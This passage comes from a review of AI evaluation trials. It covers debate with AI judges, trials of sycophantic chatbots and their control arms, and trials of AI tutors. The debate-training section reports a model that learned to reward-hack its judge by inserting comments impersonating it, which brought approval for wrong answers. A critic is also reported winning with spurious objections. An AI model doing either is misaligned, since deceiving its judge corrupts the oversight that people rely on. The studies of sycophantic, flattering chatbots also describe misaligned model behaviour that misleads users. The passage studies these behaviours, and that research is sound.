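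Participants gave the right answer 72 times when GPT-3.5's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model had switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that people would have fewer contradictions to find if the model were more consistent or more deceptive.

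The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and aimed to spend about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers' final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

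Twenty minutes of research per question therefore left people about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer unread. Neither study tested a full debate with rebuttals, and both used models that are now old, but they show why a protocol that beats people working alone may not be worth using. In an earlier study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a model had outperformed both the model and people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that data and found that, on factual questions, accuracy was lower in longer conversations. They suggest that participants may have done well by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows nearly everything they know.

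### Debate as a training method

All the results so far, except Arnesen and colleagues' training experiment, concern a judge's verdicts on finished arguments. But a judge who makes few mistakes at first may make many more once a model in training has learned to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model writes an answer and a judge model's approval is its reward.

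The experiment trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the debate condition, the same model also learned to play a critic. If the judge approved an answer in six of eight votes, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A third version received rewards from the answer key and served as an upper reference point.

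On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the ordinary method, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the ordinary method and the answer key.

The larger difference appeared after the peak, when the model trained by the ordinary method won more approval for wrong answers. One tactic was to insert comments impersonating the judge, which it did about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Debate kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. In real use there may be no answer key to show when to stop training, so the ordinary method's 72.6% is a generous baseline.

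The debate condition needed careful tuning. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They also trained debate at a quarter of the single-player method's learning rate. Slower learning might delay exploitation of the judge, though it wouldn't obviously explain debate's higher peak. They also tried two changes to the single-player method, showing the judge pairs of solutions and requiring numbered steps, but both made it worse.

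A rebuttal from the author did not help with the standard judge. It did help when the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The finding that a single critique is enough may therefore not hold for training with very weak judges.

According to Kenton and colleagues, debate training also raised accuracy in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the judge got worse. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, on which their model already did well before training.

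### Roger's predictions

None of these experiments tests Roger's predictions about experts trained by reinforcement learning, which gave open consultancy a 70% chance of winning on QuALITY and a 50% chance on GPQA. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser choose its answer but did not train it to persuade the judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained their models on QuALITY but assigned them sides instead of letting them choose.

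The ordinary RLAIF baseline comes closest to what Roger had in mind, because the model chooses its own answer and training rewards it for convincing the judge. Debate beat it, first narrowly and then by a growing margin as the model learned to deceive the judge. That is evidence against Roger's expectation that training would push an expert towards the truth, but it comes from maths problems, for which Roger made no forecast. Testing the 70% prediction would require training a consultant on QuALITY to choose its own side, and training the debaters equally carefully. The researchers should report accuracy throughout training, because the winner could depend on when they stop.

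## Trials on beliefs and decisions

The judges in the debate experiments were looking for a correct answer. People also consult chat models about savings, quarrels and politics, where there is often no established correct answer, so trials in these areas usually measure how much a conversation changes people's choices or opinions. When those choices or opinions differ between the users of two chatbots, either chatbot could be responsible, so what researchers can conclude depends on which arms the trial has.

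### Three arms where two would have misled

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 US adults decision problems from economics, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger or how much money to put into a fund. Each person worked through ten of 30 problems. After reading a problem, participants said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned either to make their final choice straight away or to talk first, for up to four minutes, with a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic one. Everyone went through all three conditions, on different problems.

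The two chatbots ran on the same models (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2) with the same instructions, except that the more sycophantic version had one extra sentence: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." The researchers checked the conversations against a list of 201 considerations. On average, 62% of the baseline chatbot's points supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic one.

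Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation, their main outcome, as the average final choice of people who had leaned towards a higher number minus that of people who had leaned towards a lower one. Without a chat, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. The table shows how each chatbot changed it.

| Chatbot | Change among people leaning up | Change among people leaning down | Change in the gap |
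|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.113 | +0.103 | −0.216 |
| More sycophantic | −0.012 | +0.021 | −0.033 |

The baseline chatbot moved both groups towards the middle and closed about a fifth of the gap between them, even though it mostly supported what people were already inclined to do. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot made about the same choices as they would have without a chat (p = 0.34).

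Suppose the trial had contained only the two chatbots. The gap was 0.183 wider with the more sycophantic one, and a team could easily have reported that sycophantic AI drives people's choices apart. The no-chat arm makes it possible to split that figure:

0.183 = 0.216 − 0.033

The baseline chatbot had a moderating effect of 0.216. The more sycophantic chatbot also had a slight moderating effect, of 0.033, which reduces the difference between the two chatbots. On average, neither chatbot pushed people further apart than they would have been alone.

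With only the no-chat and baseline-chat arms, the trial would have found that a somewhat sycophantic model moderates choices, and a reader might have concluded that sycophancy does no harm or even helps. In the third, more sycophantic arm, the additional sycophancy removed most of the benefit. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the baseline chatbot would increase polarisation, and only six predicted both that it would reduce polarisation and that sycophancy would increase it.

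A narrower gap isn't necessarily an improvement, since people who lean in different directions may have good reasons to choose differently. On problems with a correct answer, the baseline chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with no chat. It also made people more certain of their choices on all kinds of problem. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by more and reduced errors by less, though the difference in errors was not always significant. A trial that measured only certainty would have ranked the more sycophantic chatbot first.

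### What the no-chat arm leaves open

People in the no-chat arm went straight to their decision, while people in the other arms spent about three more minutes on the problem. The extra thinking time could therefore explain some of the moderation. Conlon and Schwardmann reject this explanation because the effect depended on what the chatbot said and was no larger on problems where people deliberated longer.

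The more sycophantic arm doesn't rule out the explanation that time to think moderated people's choices. That arm took the same time and didn't moderate choices, which seems to count against the explanation, but the same result would appear if three minutes of thought moderated choices by about 0.2 standard deviations and the chatbot's encouragement pushed them back by nearly as much. The comparison between problems doesn't rule it out either, since the problems that take longest differ in other ways. A fourth group that spent three minutes writing about its decision without AI would have tested the explanation directly. The improvement in accuracy suggests that people learned something from the chatbot, although they might also have made fewer errors with more time.

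The trial also lacks a challenging arm, so it doesn't show how much more moderation a challenging model would produce than a default one, but the data allow a rough guess. Across problems and chatbots, each extra percentage point of supporting considerations went with 0.011 standard deviations less moderation. A model that raised as many points against the user's leaning as for it would have a supporting share 12 points below the baseline chatbot's. If the relationship held, this model would narrow the gap by about 0.216 + 12 × 0.011, or 0.35 standard deviations. Default chat would then be a noticeably weaker control. But a chatbot that people find irritating might do worse than this estimate.

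Conlon and Schwardmann committed in advance to a broad set of problems designed by other researchers, so they are unlikely to have picked cases to suit their result. The moderating effect appeared in 25 of the 30 problems, though it was statistically significant in only ten. They accept that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake, or when a task requires people to look for evidence against their own idea. They cite Batista and Griffiths's *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) as evidence that AI can increase confirmation bias in a classic test of this kind from 1960.

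### Agreement compared with disapproval

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they had written an online post about a personal conflict, and that the online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds.

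People who had talked with the agreeing model rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people who had talked with the disapproving one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make other repairs. The differences were larger for the imagined conflicts. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing advice.

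According to the title, sycophantic AI "decreases" good intentions, but the experiments had no group without AI advice and no neutral chatbot. The 1.04-point difference is about 25% of the disapproving group's average, which implies averages of roughly 4.2 in that group and 5.2 in the agreeing group. If people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 4.2, the agreeing model made its users more self-righteous. If they would have averaged 5.2, the agreeing model changed nothing, and the disapproving model persuaded its users that they had behaved badly. A figure in between would mean that both models had an effect. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the economics trial, nearly all of the difference between the chatbots came from the less sycophantic one.

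One defence of the design is that the agreeing model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. The agreeing arm can therefore stand in for default chat, and the comparison usefully estimates what would change if people moved from today's chatbots to a disapproving one. That estimate doesn't require a group without AI. But as Conlon and Schwardmann point out, such a group is needed to support the wider claim that AI advice makes people behave worse than they otherwise would.

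The disapproving model is also a poor example of a challenging control. According to the study's 2025 preprint, one version of GPT-4o in the live conversations had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite. Neither could change its verdict in response to a good reason. The researchers had asked for conflicts that resembled ambiguous situations, so some participants had probably done nothing wrong, and the disapproving model told them that they had. More apologies from those people would not be an improvement. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem, because the community's verdict gives an outside reason to think that the disapproving reply was right.

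Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral arm and explain that one is difficult to build because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. A control group in which participants discuss something else, or write about their conflicts without getting advice, avoids this problem.

### An off-topic conversation as the control

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used an off-topic conversation in a study of political opinions. Hedrih (2026) describes the study's three experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after talking with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the default model, a second with a model that validated their views, and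 a third with one that questioned their beliefs and tried to open them to other perspectives. The fourth group talked with the model about owning dogs and cats.

The group that talked about pets is an active control, so a difference between it and the other groups more likely comes from what the chatbot said about gun control than from the act of chatting.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating model made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme, and the disagreeable model made them 2.28 points less extreme, than in the control group. If both figures use the same control, a trial with only those two arms would have found a difference of 4.96 points, with about half due to each chatbot, unlike in the economics trial. The default model did not significantly increase extremity, which suggests that results for a model instructed to validate people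 shouldn't be used to estimate the effects of ordinary chat.

Accounts of the study vary in how firmly they say that the disagreeable chatbot moderated people's views. Iyer's figure comes from a comparison with the group that talked about pets. The study's abstract says that disagreeable chatbots reduced both extremity and certainty, without naming the comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann are more cautious, writing that the specially instructed models "sometimes" shifted attitudes. The evidence is reasonably good that challenging people can moderate their political views compared with an unrelated conversation, but it doesn't establish that this happens on every topic.

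The third experiment examined what makes the chatbots effective. It had no default arm and compared validating chatbots with disagreeable ones, each in versions that gave facts and versions that didn't. When both gave facts, the validating chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one. Iyer reports no difference when neither gave facts. The comparison doesn't show whether supportive facts made one group more extreme or opposing facts made the other more moderate. It does suggest that objections need facts behind them, so a challenging control that only expresses disagreement could be nearly as weak as one that only agrees.

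Similarly, in the economics trial, the share of supporting arguments in a conversation predicted its effect on choices better than the chatbot's agreement or flattery did. A team that checks its control's transcripts should therefore count the relevant considerations on each side as well as the control's objections.

### Several active controls in one trial

Giving each part of a protocol its own control group can show which part changes people's minds. Researchers at Stanford and other universities did this with a Socratic dialogue, in which a model asks people open questions about their own arguments. Participants considered whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy firearms. The trial's registration, Braley and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, lists five conditions, with about 300 people planned for each.

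| Condition | What participants do | What a comparison with it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answer a model's questions about their argument | (The protocol under test) |
| Reflective paragraph | Write four or five sentences in support of their view, without AI | Thinking about one's reasons alone |
| Emotion regulation | Talk with a model about their feelings on the issue | A conversation with AI that leaves the argument aside |
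| Grammar correction | Have a model improve their spelling and phrasing | Using AI and writing more clearly |
| Waiting | Wait two minutes for a page to load | The passage of time |

Enríquez (2025), in *Beyond argumentation*, reports that the Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions more than reflective writing, emotion regulation or grammar correction did. The comparison with reflective writing is the most informative because both groups had to produce reasons for their view, so the extra moderation probably came from the questioning. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) notes that the model introduced no outside information. New information therefore cannot explain this result, though it may explain the results of the trials with ordinary chatbots.

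A second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification, but compared the Socratic dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions moderated them and made more donations across party lines. Because this experiment had no reflective-writing control, it can't separate the effect of the model's questions from the effect of thinking about the issue. The first experiment makes the questions a plausible cause, but it tested only one topic. On abortion, where the effects were largest, a few minutes of private reflection might have produced much of the change.

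The registered plan also allowed the researchers to combine the control groups if tests found them equivalent. Combining them reduces the number of participants needed but can hide a strong control among weak ones. With 300 people in each group, a comparison of two controls has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations. Two controls could differ by 0.15 standard deviations and still appear equivalent, and their pooled average would then be easier to beat than the stronger control. Reporting the protocol's lead over each control separately avoids this problem.

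Based on an analysis of the transcripts, Enríquez attributes the moderation to people considering other perspectives. It did not come from better arguments, although the first outcome in the plan was a score for how thoughtful people's arguments were. A month later, the effects had only partly persisted.

The design has no control in which people could ask a default chat model about the policy. It can therefore show that Socratic questions do more than several plausible activities, but not that they do more than a default chat model, which most participants could use at home.

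### An opponent or a partner

How a challenge is made could matter as much as its content. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue with GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting. In half of the AI conditions, people defended their own view against the model. In the other half, they argued against their own view while the model defended it. The model either debated to win or discussed the issue to find common ground. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone, either for or against their own view.

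The adversarial and collaborative versions reduced hostility towards the other side by similar amounts among people who defended their own view. Among people who argued against their own view, the collaborative version reduced hostility by 0.26 standard deviations more. A control may therefore be able to challenge people's real opinions politely without becoming weaker.

The comparison with essay writing shows how an average across designs can mislead. The researchers measured how well people felt they understood the other side's perspective. Among people who defended their own view, those who talked with the model scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than those who wrote an essay. Among people who argued against their own view, those who talked with the model scored 0.53 lower. The two effects average about 0.1, and the pooled comparison found no significant benefit. From that result alone,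 a reader might conclude that dialogue with AI makes no difference, when it apparently helped in one arrangement and did harm in the other.

To explain the harm, Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who were arguing against their own view may have been discouraged from reconsidering it when they heard a fluent model defend it. If so, a model can reinforce people's opinions while arguing against the side they were assigned. A team that assigns sides should check whether the model is challenging the participant's actual belief or only the assigned position.

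The essay groups were much too small for firm conclusions about the value of an AI partner. Among people who defended their own view, AI reduced hostility by 0.33 standard deviations more than the essay did (p = 0.058), but the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was at least about half a standard deviation. The essays also differed from the dialogues in two ways, since they involved neither a model nor an exchange. Zhu and colleagues propose a live conversation between two people as a better control for the effect of the AI itself. To measure the value of the guided steps and assigned roles, a team would also need an ordinary chat with a model told to object.

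The table compares the arms of the five trials, using the first experiment from Rathje and colleagues and from Enríquez.

| Trial | No AI | AI without help on the argument | Default chat | Agreeing model | Challenging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, always disapproving |
| Rathje and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
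| Enríquez | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only as the Socratic protocol |
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Only as a structured dialogue |

Some of these trials test a structured protocol and others test a model simply prompted to challenge the user, but none compares the two. Rathje and colleagues provide the best reason to make this comparison, because their disagreeable chatbot apparently moderated views with little more than an instruction.

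### Weaker and stronger comparators

Researchers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave one group an assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice, a second group a deliberately biased assistant, and the control group a weaker model. The first two groups both made better forecasts than the control group.

The biased assistant is useful for the same reason as the extra arms in the economics trial. Without it, the researchers could have credited the improvement to the good forecasting instructions. Since bad instructions also helped, much of the benefit may have come from something the two assistants shared, such as a more capable model. The natural control for the value of the instructions would be the same model with no forecasting instructions. Using a weaker model as the control confounds the quality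 of the advice with the quality of the model.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) used a much stronger control, comparing AI with debate champions and professional canvassers. AI was more persuasive than the champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations. If the researchers had recruited untrained volunteers instead, a win for AI would have left open whether a skilled person could do better. Using experts makes the result more convincing evidence about persuasion, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions after talking with AI, because a persuasive adviser can also lead people to a false belief.

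### How people receive a challenging assistant

In several of these trials, researchers asked participants what they thought of their chatbot. The answers help show how likely people are to abandon a control that challenges them. They seem to conflict because the researchers compared different things.

| Trial | Comparison | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic with baseline | The baseline, by a little |
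| Cheng and colleagues | Agreeing with disapproving | The agreeing model |
| Rathje and colleagues | Validating with disagreeable | The validating model |

In the economics trial, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference was only marginally significant. In the trial about quarrels, people rated the agreeing advice 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were about 13% more willing to return to the agreeing model. Both results would make sense if most people like roughly the amount of agreement that current models provide, gain nothing from extra encouragement, and dislike being told they are wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann think companies may already have adjusted their models to this preference.

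Participants in the study by Rathje and colleagues saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and validating ones as unbiased, though the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a side. A trial that relies on participants' fairness ratings could therefore misjudge whether its control was balanced. Outside coders who read the transcripts can judge this better.

Low trust doesn't necessarily make advice ineffective. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants read identical replies that the researchers attributed to either a person or an AI. They trusted the advice less when they believed it came from an AI, but it changed their judgements just as much. If the same is true of distrust caused by disagreement, a challenging control could work on people who would never choose it.

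Participants' comments in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) suggest why some people object to a chatbot that challenges them. One person found it "strange" that the chatbot questioned a decision not to vote, and another felt that it was not doing what they had asked. Some called its tone "snarky" or "rude", while others found it playful. A control can avoid complaints about tone by being courteous, and perhaps some complaints about the challenge itself by explaining at the start that it will raise objections.

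People can value an assistant that disagrees with them. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) compared chatbots that opposed, reinforced or balanced participants' opinions during online discussions. Participants tended to praise the opposing chatbot for its reasoning and logical arguments, and the other two for being friendly, responsive and knowledgeable. Seven people explicitly called the opposing chatbot useful, compared with six for the balanced one and four for the reinforcing one, though these numbers are too small to rank the three.

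Ratings taken straight after a conversation may also miss later effects. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. Sycophantic models gave users immediate emotional support, but dealing with other people came to feel harder and less rewarding. A trial that ends after one session would record the support but not the later harm, and could make an agreeable control look better for its users than it is.

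## Trials of tutors and thinking aids

Later effects matter especially in education because students are supposed to manage without help afterwards. An assistant that does the work for them can raise their marks while they have it but leave them less skilled once it is gone. A trial of a tutor therefore needs a later test without AI as well as a good control.

### A guarded tutor, plain GPT-4 and no AI

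*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two assistants in mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

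Whole classes were assigned to one of three arms, which differed only in the help students had during practice: textbooks and notes, GPT Base, or GPT Tutor. GPT Base was a chat window much like ChatGPT, and GPT Tutor was the same window with a longer prompt. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes examples of both prompts. GPT Base was prompted to help the student solve the problem and to follow the student's instructions carefully, which makes it close to a default chat model. GPT Tutor was prompted to ask for the student's own work, start with small hints and never give the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

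The table gives average marks out of 100, calculated by adding each assistant's estimated effect to the average of the group without AI.

| Arm | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

On the exam, GPT Tutor's students did about as well as students who had only textbooks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. Compared with GPT Base, the tutor was 5 points ahead, a 19% improvement. That lead splits like the gap in the town study:

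31.7 − 26.7 = (31.7 − 32.1) + (32.1 − 26.7), or 5.0 = −0.4 + 5.4

All of the tutor's lead comes from the harm that GPT Base did. If the trial had included only the two assistants, a team could have truthfully reported that a guarded tutor raises exam marks by 19% over plain GPT-4, and many readers would have assumed that students learn more with the tutor than without it. The 19% is still the right figure for a school whose students already practise with ChatGPT. A school choosing between the tutor and textbooks needs the other comparison, which shows no gain. (Judging by the published standard errors, the 5-point difference between the assistants is at the threshold of statistical significance or somewhat beyond it.)

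Practice marks would have been misleading in a different way, because students who used plain GPT-4 (GPT Base) scored well above those who used textbooks. Students also misjudged their own results. Those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two main ways: it had the teachers' correct solutions, and it withheld solutions from students. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Much of the tutor's 22-point lead on those problems could therefore come from the teachers' solutions rather than its way of teaching.

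Wrong answers from GPT Base probably don't explain the exam results. Students did worse in practice on problems where GPT Base often made logical errors, but the researchers found no sign that those errors carried over to the matching exam problems. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that students had used it as a crutch. A fourth arm, GPT Base with the correct solutions added to its prompt, would have tested this explanation. If students who could get a correct answer on request still did badly on the exam, that would mean withholding the answer protects learning. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so default chat today is probably closer to that fourth arm than to GPT Base.

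### MAIKE and its control chatbot

The trial of the Socratic writing tutor MAIKE used a much stronger control, a chatbot that was also instructed not to do the students' work. The trial ran in June and July 2026 with 65 students from Theory of Knowledge classes at four Swiss secondary schools. They spent about 30 minutes writing an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then about an hour revising it with one of the two chatbots.

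Both chatbots ran on the same small open model, Ministral 3 8B, and had the same essay editor and buttons. Both had a "Think" mode for discussing ideas and a "Write" mode for planning changes to the essay. The control was instructed by a single prompt to support the student without giving answers, rewriting the essay or supplying corrected text. On each turn, it received the essay question, the current draft and the conversation so far, and returned one short message.

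MAIKE's extra components generated eight questions about weak points in each draft and chose one to begin with. They also recorded what the student seemed to understand, and drafted three replies to each message before selecting the best. Because so much else was the same for both groups, the trial tests these components quite directly. The trial can't show whether the two modes or the ban on supplying text are useful, because both groups had them.

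Two teachers scored each student's first and last drafts without knowing which was which or which chatbot the student had used. They rated five traits from 0 to 2. The researchers dropped two traits because the teachers agreed on them no better than chance, and added up the scores for the other three (logic, rhetoric and rebuttal of opposing arguments). They also excluded three students who had mostly joked with the chatbot, tried to hack it or asked it to write the essay.

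| | MAIKE | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Total score rose | 12 of 30 students | 13 of 32 students |
| Total score fell | 0 of 30 | 3 of 32 |
| Logic score rose | 5 of 30 | 11 of 32 |
| Messages that discussed ideas | 56% | 44% |

About 40% of students in each group improved their essays. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 percentage points in favour of the control to 24 in favour of MAIKE, so the trial rules out only a very large benefit. With about 31 students per group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 73% of students in the MAIKE group improved their essays. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would require about 385 students per group.

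*Thinking Is Not Writing* suggests that MAIKE's diagnosis may have protected students from harmful revisions, since no MAIKE user's total score fell, while three control students' scores did. But a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The control group had more improvements in logic, which could also be chance and is about as strong a reason to favour the control.

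The groups differed most clearly in their conversations. MAIKE users wrote a larger share of messages about claims, reasons and examples (56%, against 44% for control users), while control users more often asked about wording or requested feedback. These percentages pool all the messages in each group, so students who wrote more messages count for more. When the researchers compared students instead, and counted only messages about ideas or the surface of the text, the share about ideas was about 16 percentage points higher for MAIKE users (p = 0.029, or 0.087 after correction for multiple tests).

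Even if that difference is real, it is weak evidence of better thinking. MAIKE asks students about their ideas, so it naturally gets more replies about ideas, and the count included replies that took up an idea from the chatbot. The count is closer to a manipulation check than to an outcome measure. It shows that MAIKE changed the conversation as intended, but the essay scores show no matching improvement.

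MAIKE users who more often discussed an idea and then made a substantial edit tended to improve their scores more (a correlation of 0.49, compared with −0.14 in the control group). This was the strongest result among 13 measures, and more motivated students may have both done this more often and improved more. It could be worth testing whether the habit itself helps by assigning some students to a chatbot that prompts them to edit after each discussion.

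MAIKE was also slower. Its median reply took 18 seconds, compared with 4 for the control, which added roughly four minutes of waiting over the session. A faster version might do a little better. The small model may also have misjudged some essays and generated questions about problems that weren't there.

The trial had no group that revised alone, so it can't show that either chatbot helped. An hour of rereading might have improved 40% of the essays too. The students also didn't write a second essay without help, and the mathematics trial shows how much the ranking can change once the assistant is gone. One tutoring prompt, with one model call per turn, did about as well on essay scores as a system with many calls, which should interest other teams. If the control had written paragraphs on request, MAIKE might have looked much better or much worse, depending on whether the researchers scored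 the assisted essay or a later one.

### A Socratic agent and a generic chatbot

Other Socratic tutors have outperformed their controls. In a 2026 study by Namaziandost and Teng, cited in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, learners of English as a foreign language made larger gains in critical thinking, argumentation and beliefs about knowledge with a Socratic agent than with a generic chatbot or no AI.

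The choice of control may explain the contrast with MAIKE. A generic chatbot may hand over an argument when a learner asks for one, whereas MAIKE's control was instructed not to. But the two studies also differed in their students and outcomes, and those differences may explain the contrast instead. A trial with three chatbots (Socratic, generic, and generic with a tutoring prompt) could show whether the control is the reason.

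*Thinking Is Not Writing* also describes a comparison with human feedback, which is the real alternative for many schools. In a study by Wang, some second-language students used a Socratic assistant that only asked questions, while others had ordinary feedback from teachers and classmates. The students who used the assistant improved more in their use of evidence and counterarguments, but did not improve more in stating a position. The assistant took its questions from a prepared list, so a Socratic tutor may not need to analyse each essay as MAIKE does.

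### One agent, several agents or none

A protocol with several AI agents should have to beat a single agent, for the same reason that multi-agent debate should have to beat a majority vote. In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several agents with one in a study of 46 students learning to read research papers critically. Over two weeks, each student read six papers, answered at least 18 questions about them and revised the answers. One group got comments from three agents representing different academic disciplines, another got comments from one agent, and the third saw only a fixed message encouraging them to improve their answers.

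Before and after the training, the students answered set questions about a paper, and four doctoral students graded the answers. Both groups with agents improved by more than one standard deviation (1.28 with several agents and 1.18 with one). The group without agents did not improve significantly overall, and improvement differed significantly between the three groups.

The single-agent group suggests that one commentator provides most of the benefit. Comparing only several agents with none would have made the result look like strong support for a panel of experts. With 15 students in each of these groups, though, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation, so several agents might still have a moderate advantage over one. The comparison is also flawed, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, because software chose the three agents' disciplines to suit each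 section of the paper, while the single agent kept one discipline throughout.

Extra agents also seemed to have drawbacks. Four of the 15 students with several agents complained of nitpicking or formulaic feedback, and nobody with a single agent did. Twelve of the 15 never highlighted or commented on the paper itself, compared with four of 15 in the single-agent group.

The fixed message was a weak control for any claim about agents with different areas of expertise because it couldn't respond to what a student had written. Seven of the 16 students who received it named it the least helpful feature. Any competent comment on their answers might have been an improvement. Comparing the agents with a default chat model that read each answer and suggested changes would have shown how much the agents' disciplines contributed.

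### Accepting advice with and without a reason

A control can also separate the parts of a simple procedure. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) asked university students to write a short proposal for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions. Four were deliberately flawed, for example by citing an invented theory or recommending irrelevant data. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, while another group of 64 also had to write a reason each time.

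| Group | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision and reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Students who wrote reasons became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just rejecting more advice overall. They accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion on average.

Another 62 students first chose whether to accept all, some or none of the suggestions, as commercial writing tools often allow. A software error made their later choices unusable, but not this first one. Of these students, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of those who decided on each suggestion separately and 16% of those who gave reasons. Requiring eight clicks instead of one therefore seems to have had very little effect. Without the decision-only group, the researchers could not have told whether separate decisions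 or written reasons made the difference.

The control doesn't quite establish the paper's conclusion that having to explain a decision is what helped. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for the decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. The extra time alone might have helped, or the request for reasons might have hinted that some suggestions were bad. However, the hint alone would probably have made students more suspicious of sound advice too, which didn't happen.

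The reasons students gave often lacked substance. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, and only 14 of those who rejected the invented theory mentioned a factual problem with it. Tao and colleagues propose a further control in which students write for the same length of time about something that doesn't involve judging the advice. Half the suggestions in the trial were flawed, a much higher share than a current model would normally produce, so the benefit per student would be smaller in ordinary use.

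### Answering before asking for help

Another simple procedure is to make people answer a question before they see the AI's answer. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, tested it on two well-known puzzles that tempt people into a wrong answer. One was the Monty Hall problem, about whether to switch doors in a game show. People with no help chose the right answer 33.0% of the time. Those who could consult ChatGPT straight away scored 48.8%, and those who had the chance to answer first and consult it afterwards scored 66.7%. The total gain splits almost evenly:

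66.7 − 33.0 = (66.7 − 48.8) + (48.8 − 33.0), or 33.7 = 17.9 + 15.8

A trial without the direct-help group would have credited the whole 33.7 points to the procedure, when about half came from having ChatGPT available.

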